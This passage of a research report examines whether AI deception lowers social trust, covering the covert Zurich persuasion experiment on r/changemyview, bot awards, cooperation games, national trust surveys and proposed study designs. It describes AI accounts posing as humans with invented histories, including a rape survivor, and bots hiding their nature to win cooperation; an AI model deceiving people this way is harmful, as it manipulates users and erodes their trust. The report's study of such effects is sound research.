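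The draft also reported that no user had raised the possibility of AI. This fits the idea that covert influence has little effect on trust while it goes undetected. But some users may have had doubts they didn't voice, because the forum discourages members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith.

After the disclosure, people who had never talked to the accounts also had reason to wonder about their past and future conversations. A member who learned they had comforted a machine posing as a rape survivor might hesitate to comfort the next person with a similar story, even though that person would probably be real. In this respect the experiment resembles the romance-baiting scam more than the political campaigns, because the invented histories appealed to readers' sympathy as well as their judgement.

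The Zurich case is limited evidence about trust. Nobody surveyed members before and after the disclosure, and those who posted angry comments may not represent the millions of other members. The anger was also directed at the researchers and their university, whom everyone could identify. In a real influence campaign, members might know only that some of the accounts around them were fake, and would then have only one another to suspect. The case could therefore understate the damage to trust between members. But it could also overstate it, because members had a particular reason to resent researchers who had experimented on them.

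Forum records might help to settle whether the disclosure made members more guarded. If it did, they may have awarded fewer deltas or shared fewer personal experiences after April 2025 than members of comparable forums.

### Awards from people and bots

Oda and colleagues began an experiment on Reddit in the same month, with much milder methods. They gave small awards to users in 12 advice and general-knowledge forums, avoiding politics and sensitive topics. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message with each award praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a comparison group that received no awards.

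The awards didn't make people post more over the next 12 hours. People who won the bot's lottery posted less than the comparison group, and in a less positive tone. Users replied to the human-looking account more often than to the bot, and more often when it praised their logic or morals than when it mentioned a lottery.

The lottery result is weak. Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust for the number of comparisons, since some will look significant by chance, but reported unadjusted figures. The clearest lottery result, on the amount of text people wrote, had a p-value of 0.009. A simple correction for just the eight kinds of award, ignoring the other outcomes, would require a p-value below about 0.006. The lack of any benefit is more interesting, because an earlier and larger Reddit experiment found that awards increased people's contributions.

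Oda and colleagues speculate that the commercialisation of platforms and the spread of AI agents have made users more cynical, so that small gestures from strangers mean less. If so, this would be an indirect effect on ordinary friendliness. But Reddit also replaced its award system between the two experiments, and the earlier awards were anonymous. Either change could explain the difference, and neither experiment measured trust. (Oda and colleagues also acted without users' consent, and Reddit quietly restricted two of their "human" accounts.)

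### Cooperating in a group that includes AI

Bots may become ordinary members of groups even when nobody hides that they are bots. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, first released in January 2026) tested whether people cooperate less when they believe one member of their group is an AI.

The experimenters put three people in a group with a computer-controlled player. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 150 tokens. But each token returns only 0.375 to the person who gives it, so a selfish player gives nothing and still receives a share of what the others give.

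Some groups thought that the fourth player was human, and others that it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to how much the 236 participants contributed, and a further test indicated that any difference was smaller than five tokens. Participants responded mainly to how much the group had given in the previous round. Participants then played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with another member of their group, and whether the fourth player had been labelled human or AI again made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes people less cooperative with each other.

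However, players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had given little. Someone who can see that the AI contributes nothing might react differently. Mutzner and colleagues note that earlier studies, mostly of pairs, consistently found that people cooperate less with AI partners than with human ones, which researchers call the machine penalty.

One of the experiments on pairs suggests why operators might hide their bots. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were bots. Labelling bots honestly can therefore reduce cooperation with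 them. Hiding them preserves that cooperation only until someone finds out, and the reaction of r/changemyview members shows how people may respond when they do.

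## National trust trends and study designs that could isolate AI's effect

If AI deception were making whole societies less trusting, as link 4 of the chain claims, national surveys should eventually show it. Researchers have asked about trust for decades, so they can compare the years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with the years before. But other things also affect trust, so a fall after 2022 wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, and trust could stay steady despite harm from AI if something else raised it at the same time.

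### The long American decline

Americans were losing trust in each other long before chatbots. *Americans’ Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. The paper discusses several possible causes, including political polarization, income inequality, the decline of religion, more time spent alone and the internet, but it doesn't claim that any of them caused the fall.

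The trend after 2018 is less clear. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an anonymous web essay based on the survey's data, puts the 2024 figure at 24.8%. Taken at face value, trust fell by nine points in six years, after falling by 12 in the previous 46. But the survey also changed in those six years. Until 2018 interviewers mostly met people in person, whereas in 2024 some people answered online, according to NORC, which runs the survey. People may find it easier to admit distrust online than to an interviewer. Pew Research Center left out the 2021 results because of this change, according to its *Methodology*.

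However, online answers may not be the whole explanation. Pew Research Center put the same question to 36,908 Americans in 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them online or on paper, and 34% said that most people can be trusted. That is nine points higher than the 24.8% found by a survey conducted within about a year of Pew's. Until someone explains the gap, the 24.8% is poor evidence of a sudden collapse in trust.

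Other versions of the question show no decline. In the General Social Survey, the alternative to saying that most people can be trusted is "you can't be too careful", which many fairly trusting people would accept. When the alternative was that most people can't be trusted, 52% of Americans chose trust in 2018 and 55% did in February 2025. Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026) reports similar figures for that wording, with 55% in 2021, a low of 51% in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

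The same polls suggest that trust could keep falling without any effect from AI, as older people die and less trusting young people reach adulthood. In 2026, 77% of Americans born before 1960 said most people can be trusted, compared with 35% of those born in the 2000s. Suppose 1.2% of adults die each year, all from the oldest group, and the same number of people turn 18 and are as trusting as the youngest group. National trust would then fall by about half a percentage point a year (1.2% of 42 points) even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers who blamed AI for any fall in trust after 2022 would wrongly count this decline as part of AI's effect.

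Trust hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, partly because it rose from 23% to 35% among the youngest group. That group now includes more people in their mid-twenties, who may be more trusting than teenagers. Young people are also the heaviest users of social media, but within each age group the Marquette Law School Poll found no consistent link between trust and the number of social media platforms a person used. This evidence is only correlational, but it counts against the simple claim that more time online means less trust.

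### Trust in other countries

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives figures for 12 countries where people answered the same question, whether most people can or can't be trusted, in both 2020 and 2025.

| Country | Trusting in 2020 | Trusting in 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59% | 72% | +13 |
| Sweden | 71% | 83% | +12 |
| Netherlands | 74% | 79% | +5 |
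| South Korea | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| Spain | 53% | 57% | +4 |
| Canada | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| United States | 53% | 55% | +2 |
| Japan | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| Australia | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Italy | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 64% | −3 |
| France | 50% | 44% | −6 |

People in all these countries gained access to generative AI during those five years, and trust clearly fell only in France. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) reports interviews with 28,333 people in the 24 countries outside the United States, about 1,200 per country. With samples of that size, chance alone can produce a difference of about four points between two surveys, so the British fall may not be real.

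The table is good evidence against a large and general loss of trust, but it can't rule out a small one. The 2020 surveys took place early in the pandemic, when trust may have been unusually low, and it may have recovered since. If trust in Germany would have risen by 14 points without AI, then AI reduced the rise by one point, and we couldn't detect that from these figures. Large changes in either direction can also be misleading. In Indonesia the trusting share rose from 41% to 53% in a single year, and it's hard to believe that one adult in eight changed their mind so quickly.

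In Australia, the trend in trust differs between surveys. Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) reports that trust between people was at its lowest level this decade in June 2026, based on a poll of more than 3,500 adults. Pew, however, found the same level in 2025 as in 2020. Trust may have fallen after Pew's survey, or the two surveys may measure slightly different things.

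The World Values Survey and the European Values Study use the older wording, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. According to Our World in Data (2024), over 60% of people in the Nordic countries said most people can be trusted, compared with around 26% in France and Italy and as few as 5% in countries such as Colombia and Peru. On Pew's version, the figures for France and Italy are 44% and 43%, so wording may account for nearly 20 points there, about as much as in the United States. A chart that combined the two kinds of survey could easily show a large fall or rise in trust that never happened.

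### What a composite index can hide

Some organisations combine many questions into one measure of cohesion. The best-known long series is Australia's Scanlon Index, which the Scanlon Foundation set at 100 in 2007. According to SBS News, the index score stayed mostly in the 90s until 2017 and fell noticeably from around 2020.

*Mapping Social Cohesion 2026* (O'Donnell, Falkiner and Prentice, 2026) reports a social cohesion score of 78 for 2026, unchanged since 2023 and 14% below its pandemic peak in November 2020.

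The timing of the decline doesn't fit well with AI as a cause. Most of the fall from that peak came before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and the index has been flat in the years when people took up generative AI. O'Donnell told SBS that the decline up to 2023 came particularly with cost-of-living pressures. That is an interpretation rather than a test, but many Australians are clearly short of money. In the 2026 survey, 30% of respondents said that in the past year they had gone without meals or been unable to pay for housing, heating or cooling, medicine or healthcare.

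The overall index is flat, but answers to some of its questions have changed a lot. Xinhua's *Growing number of Australians are pessimistic about the future, survey finds* (2026) reports that the share of Australians who trust the federal government always or most of the time fell from 54% in 2020 to 31% in 2026. Agreement that multiculturalism has been good for Australia fell from 89% in 2023 to 76% in 2026. Anyone looking for an effect of AI would do better to examine the answers separately, because averaging hides such changes.

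Germany has a comparable measure, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's Social Cohesion Radar. *Social Cohesion in Germany 2017* found that cohesion was still high, though with clear signs of possible threats. Boehnke, Dragolov and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Gesellschaftlicher Zusammenhalt in Deutschland 2023*. The two studies are a useful record of German society before and just after ChatGPT's release, but comparing them can't separate AI's effect from the effects of the pandemic, the war in Europe and the high inflation that came in between.

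### Asking people whether AI is to blame

A pollster could ask people directly whether AI has made them less trusting. Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* (2026) polled 2,004 British adults in January 2026, and 53% said the increase in AI-generated content had made them trust what they saw online less. Tools for Humanity, which paid for the poll, builds technology that lets people prove online that they are human, so it benefits if the public sees bots as a serious problem.

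The sponsor's interest doesn't make the answers false, and Public First follows the British Polling Council's rules. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because it names AI as the cause. To answer accurately, people would have to know how much they would trust the internet if AI content had not increased, which nobody can observe. Someone who has become warier because a friend's account was hacked can still agree that AI is to blame. The question also concerns trust in what people see online, not trust in other people.

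People are not very good at judging national trends in trust either. In June 2026, 82% of Americans told the Marquette Law School Poll that trust in one another was shrinking and 5% that it was growing, although the poll's measure of trust had barely moved in five years. In Australia, 62% of people thought cohesion had declined over the past three or four years. The cohesion index has not moved since 2023, though some of them may have been thinking of the fall before then.

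Reports of personal experience also need checking. In the British poll, 35% said they had encountered an AI scam online in December, and 6% said they had fallen victim to one. Even if the 6% refers only to people who had encountered one, it implies that about 2% of adults fell for an AI scam in a month. That is roughly three times the share that Gallup's figures imply for a whole year in the United States. The countries differ, and some people may count merely clicking a link as falling victim, but many were probably also guessing that AI was involved.

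Such polls still show what people fear and what they say they do about it. In Public First's poll, 71% said they were more cautious about clicking links or buying things online because of AI-generated content, and 40% said they used certain services less. Records of visits and purchases could show whether people's behaviour has changed in these ways. If it has, that matters commercially and socially whether or not their fears are accurate. The German newspaper readers who trusted their paper slightly less after a quiz on AI images went on to visit it more, so changes in attitude and behaviour don't always match.

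### How little research has measured the effect

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on human well-being. Social cohesion was among the most common subjects in those 768, and research on it had recently become the most prevalent. But 64% of the work on cohesion was conceptual, meaning it argued about what AI might do without collecting data. Luna Carmeno and colleagues conclude that "empirical evidence remains scarce".

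The review also found that 51% of the studies on cohesion took a mainly negative view of AI's impact. This figure describes what researchers expect, not the probability of harm or the share of studies that detected it. The review defines cohesion broadly, to include surveillance and the concentration of power, so even some of the studies with data may not measure whether people trust each other. Its database searches ended in December 2024, so it leaves out most of the experiments on chatbots and feeds from 2025 and 2026.

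### How many people a survey needs

National surveys might miss an effect of AI simply because they are too small. Suppose 34% of people trust others, and researchers want to detect a fall to 33%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the "power" of the survey). The number of people they need in each of two separate surveys is

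*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.34 and 0.33, while 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The formula gives about 35,000 people per survey. Because it divides by the square of the difference, halving the fall that researchers want to detect quadruples the number of people needed. With 3,000 people per survey, they can reliably detect only falls of about 3.4 points or more.

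Real surveys need even more people, because some groups answer less often and researchers give their answers extra weight, which makes the results less precise. Pew's survey of 36,908 people has a margin of error of 0.8 points, while a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of about 0.5. A survey that lost as much precision as Pew's would need roughly 85,000 people instead of 35,000.

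Pooling many small surveys can help. Polarization Research Lab surveyed about 1,000 Americans every week from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and had over 124,000 responses by the November 2024 election, according to its *Election 2024 Report*. Pooling 35 weeks of such surveys would give about 35,000 answers, but it would obscure changes within that period. The lab's questions cover hostility between parties and trust in political institutions, so researchers would have to add one about trust in people in general.

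Surveying the same people twice takes fewer respondents than surveying two separate samples. When Pew Research Center questioned 4,451 Americans in both 2020 and 2025, 14% had gained trust and 11% had lost it. If about a quarter of people change their answer between surveys, a panel needs about 20,000 people to detect a one-point fall in trust, while two separate samples need 35,000 each. The panel can be smaller because people whose answers stay the same add no noise to the comparison.

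### A rough estimate for AI scams

According to Gallup, scammers trick about 6% of American adults out of money each year, which allows an estimate of how much AI scams might lower national trust through their victims. The estimate assumes that each victim's chance of saying that most people can be trusted falls by 5 points and returns to normal after two years, roughly as long as the effect lasted in China. At any time, up to 12% of adults would then be within two years of a scam, which would lower national trust by up to 0.6 points (12% of 5 points). If 12% of the scams involve AI, those scams would account for up to about 0.07 points of the decline.

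The 5-point figure is an assumption, because the Chinese study reports odds rather than percentage points. The German data suggest effects from at most about 0.07 standard deviations for property crime to 0.29 for repeated violence. On a yes-or-no question where 34% of people trust others, one standard deviation is about 47 points, so these effects equal roughly 3.3 and 14 points.

| Fall in trust among victims | National effect of all scams | Part that involves AI |
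|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points (German limit for property crime) | 0.4 points | 0.05 points |
| 5 points (assumption) | 0.6 points | 0.07 points |
| 14 points (as after repeated violence) | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |

Ordinary surveys have too few respondents to detect effects this small. Detecting a fall of 0.07 points would take about 7 million people per survey, and detecting a fall of 0.2 points would take nearly 900,000.

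The estimate depends heavily on how common scams are. A survey of over 8,000 British adults by the consumer organisation Which? found that 14% had experienced a scam in the past year. With that rate and the 5-point assumption, all scams would have an effect of 1.4 points, of which AI would account for about 0.17. The true figures would be lower if the same people fall for scams repeatedly, or if not everyone who experienced a scam lost money.

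These calculations also estimate how much lower trust is at any time, not how much it falls each year. If scams stayed equally common for a decade, they would hold trust 0.6 points below where it would otherwise be, but wouldn't make it decline any further. AI's contribution would be smaller than 0.07 points if some of the scams that involve it would have succeeded without it.

The main estimate's most important omission is people who haven't lost money to scams. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 92% of Americans encounter suspected scams at least once a month, while 17% have lost money to one at some point. As in the hypothetical town of 1,000 people, non-victims could affect overall trust more than victims do. If trust fell by one point among the 88% of adults who are not recent victims, national trust would fall by almost 0.9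 points, about 12 times AI's direct effect in the main estimate. The one-point fall is a guess, and the real figure could just as well be zero.

The sum also leaves out influences other than scams, such as political persuasion, companion chatbots and ranked feeds, some of which could raise trust. If AI filters stopped one scam in five, they would more than offset the direct effect of the 12% of scams that involve AI.

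### Designs that could attribute a change

To attribute a change in trust to AI, researchers need to compare people who are alike except in how much AI deception they encounter or hear about. Four kinds of study could make this comparison, though each would measure a different part of the effect.

| Design | Comparison | Outcome | Main threat | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Regions that have an AI product or scam filter and regions still waiting | Trust in surveys, calls answered from unknown numbers | Companies start in regions that already differ | Some people wait longer for protection |
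| Randomised communities | Whole towns or online forums with and without a change | Trust among all members, including those not directly affected | Too few communities, and contact between them | Not everyone can give consent |
| Linked panel | Changes in trust among people who met AI fraud and people who didn't | The same trust questions every year | Other events that happen at the same time | Privacy of phone, bank or chat records |
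| Repeated trust game | Players who met an AI deception and players who met none | Points sent to human strangers | Players who suspect that their partners are bots | Researchers have to deceive people |

### Introducing a scam filter in stages

A phone company that can't install a new scam filter everywhere at once could choose the order of regions by lottery. Researchers would then compare how trust changes in regions with the filter and in those still waiting. If trust rises from 40% to 41% in regions with the filter and falls from 40% to 38.5% in the others, the estimated effect is 2.5 percentage points. Without a lottery, the company would probably start where customers complain most, and trust there may already be changing at a different rate.

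Even with a lottery, criminals could call the waiting regions more often once the filter blocks them elsewhere. Trust there would then fall because of the filter, and the 2.5 points would exaggerate its benefit. Researchers could check for this by counting scam calls in all regions. As the rollout continues, they should also compare new regions only with those still waiting, because the effect may still be growing in regions that got the filter earlier.

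A filter against all scams would show how fraud affects trust, but not how much AI adds to that effect. To isolate AI, some regions could receive a filter that blocks only synthetic voices, provided that it could recognise them reliably. Companies could also stage the release of other products, such as an email assistant like the one in Critch and Russell's story, so that some regions get them a year before others. Researchers could then ask people in each region how much they trust their friends and colleagues, although emails between regions would weaken the comparison.

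Testing filters has an ethical advantage over most other ways of studying harm because it removes some deception without adding any. The remaining objection is that people in the last regions to get the filters lose money while they wait. The delay is easier to defend when the company could not have served everyone immediately, and researchers could agree in advance to end it early if the benefit turned out to be large.

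### Randomising whole communities

A trial that changes a whole town or forum can also measure how people there affect each other, unlike the feed experiments on scattered individuals.

A two-step lottery can separate direct from indirect effects. Researchers first choose towns at random, then give the scam filter to a random half of the households in those towns. Suppose trust is then 40% in towns without the filter, 41% among unprotected households in the participating towns and 43% among protected ones. The unprotected households have gained one point, which is an indirect effect, perhaps because they hear about fewer scams from people around them. The protected households have gained two points more, which is the direct effect of having the filter.

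The drawback is that such a trial must be large, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so 50 people from one town provide less information than 50 from different places. To account for this, researchers multiply the usual sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed per town and *ρ* is the share of the variation in trust that lies between towns. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 4,000 people per group when each person is assigned separately. With 50 people per town and a *ρ* of only 1%, it takes about 6,000 per group, or 120 towns. Measuring trust beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, but few organisations could run such a trial without a phone company, a platform or a government as a partner.

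A town council or a forum's moderators can approve a trial, but they can't consent for every member, so it's hard to justify exposing a community to more deception. The anger on r/changemyview shows how members can react when researchers don't ask for consent. An openly announced trial of a filter or a gentler feed is much easier to defend, although the announcement could change how much people trust each other.

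### Following the same people for years

Researchers can use a panel survey to study AI deception as it happens, without having to cause it. The German Social Cohesion Panel is suitable for this. It surveys a representative sample every year, and its first wave in 2021 included over 12,000 people, according to FGZ's *Entkoppelte Lebenswelten*. Because that wave came before ChatGPT, it provides a baseline that researchers could not create now.

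The panel would need questions about AI scams, chatbot use and warnings in the news. It would still include few victims of AI scams. At Gallup's rates, 720 of 12,000 people would fall for a scam in a year, and about 86 of those scams would involve AI. On a yes-or-no question, the panel could reliably detect a fall in trust of at least around 5 points among all scam victims, but the fall would have to be at least about 15 points among victims of AI scams. Combining several years of data, or using a scale with more answers, would make smaller falls detectable.

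People's own reports of exposure are also unreliable. Someone who has become distrustful for another reason may start to suspect AI in more of what they see, so exposure appears to have caused distrust that came first. With permission, researchers could use bank fraud reports or ask people to forward suspicious messages for analysis. But these records are very private, and the people who refuse to share them may be the least trusting in the panel.

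Even good records can't rule out every other explanation for lost trust, such as money trouble. Silver and colleagues found that Americans who weren't living comfortably were more likely to lose trust between 2020 and 2025. With a panel that recorded income and debts every year, researchers could compare victims with non-victims whose finances had changed in similar ways.

### Trust games before and after a deception

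A repeated trust game would test link 3 most directly. Participants would play with human strangers, talk with a partner online for a week, and then play with new strangers. Each participant's partner would be an AI that claims to be human and lies about a small, harmless matter, a person who tells the same harmless lie, or an honest person. Comparing the two groups that were lied to would show whether AI deception affects trust differently from human deception.

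Researchers could also vary when participants learn the truth. If half of those deceived by an AI find out before the second game and half afterwards, the difference in trust between the two halves is the effect of finding out. Comparing those who don't yet know with people who had an honest partner would show whether deception lowers trust while it stays hidden. Another group could read about the experiment before playing, which would measure the indirect effect of learning that others were deceived.

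Players might send less because they doubt that the strangers are human, and an online experiment about AI would encourage that doubt. A short video call before each game could help until AI can convincingly fake one in real time. Playing several times also teaches people how the game works, so every comparison needs a group that has played equally often. The stakes have to stay small, and researchers must tell participants the truth at the end. Learning the truth could itself lower participants' trust, which is a good reason to follow them until it recovers.

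The same approach can detect gains in trust. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people on policies such as a higher minimum wage. An AI interviewer had collected people's experiences, and some participants explored a display that let them hear the stories behind other people's views. Those participants reported more trust than the rest and saw the group's decisions as more legitimate, even though all participants encountered decisions they had opposed. With about 90 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit may also have come mostly from hearing human voices, with the AI just making them cheap to collect.

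### Why simulated societies are not enough

Researchers might avoid these costs and ethical limits by using simulations. They can give hundreds of AI agents a personality, let them post and follow each other, and expose one simulated society to deception but not another. But the results can depend on small choices in how researchers describe the agents.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this with agents based on real respondents to an American election survey. Each agent's description contained lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and a list of groups it loved or hated. With the full descriptions, the agents formed almost no cross-party ties. When the researchers removed a few of the partisan lines without changing the platform, cross-party ties rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators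 on Twitter.

No version matched the real data on every measure, so a match on one figure is not enough to justify choosing it. With the full descriptions, the gap in warmth between the parties was about 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Removing the lists of loves and hates corrected the gap but barely changed ties across party lines. Once the Democratic agents' ties looked realistic, the gap in warmth was too small. Michailidis and colleagues also cite a study in which switching the descriptions between prose and a bullet list changed cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, far more than any effect of AI on trust that researchers might hope to find.

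In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of societies with 100 agents each. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but split less into separate camps, so variety could appear to worsen or reduce polarization depending on which measure a researcher reported. Some results also did not hold when a different language model played the agents, and in one case this seems to have been caused by the models' style of answering rather than by events in the simulated society. Bin Tareaf agrees with critics that validation is the field's central unsolved problem.

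Trust poses an additional problem because language models learn from human writing, which includes many articles predicting that AI will destroy trust. An agent that reports lower trust after being given a text about cloned voices may be repeating that prediction. It has no savings to lose and no relatives whose voices a scammer could clone. Its answers also can't show how people will react to kinds of deception that nobody has written about yet.

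Simulations can still help researchers plan a study of real people. For example, researchers could use them to estimate how quickly stories about a scam might spread from participating towns to others, and therefore how far apart the towns should be.
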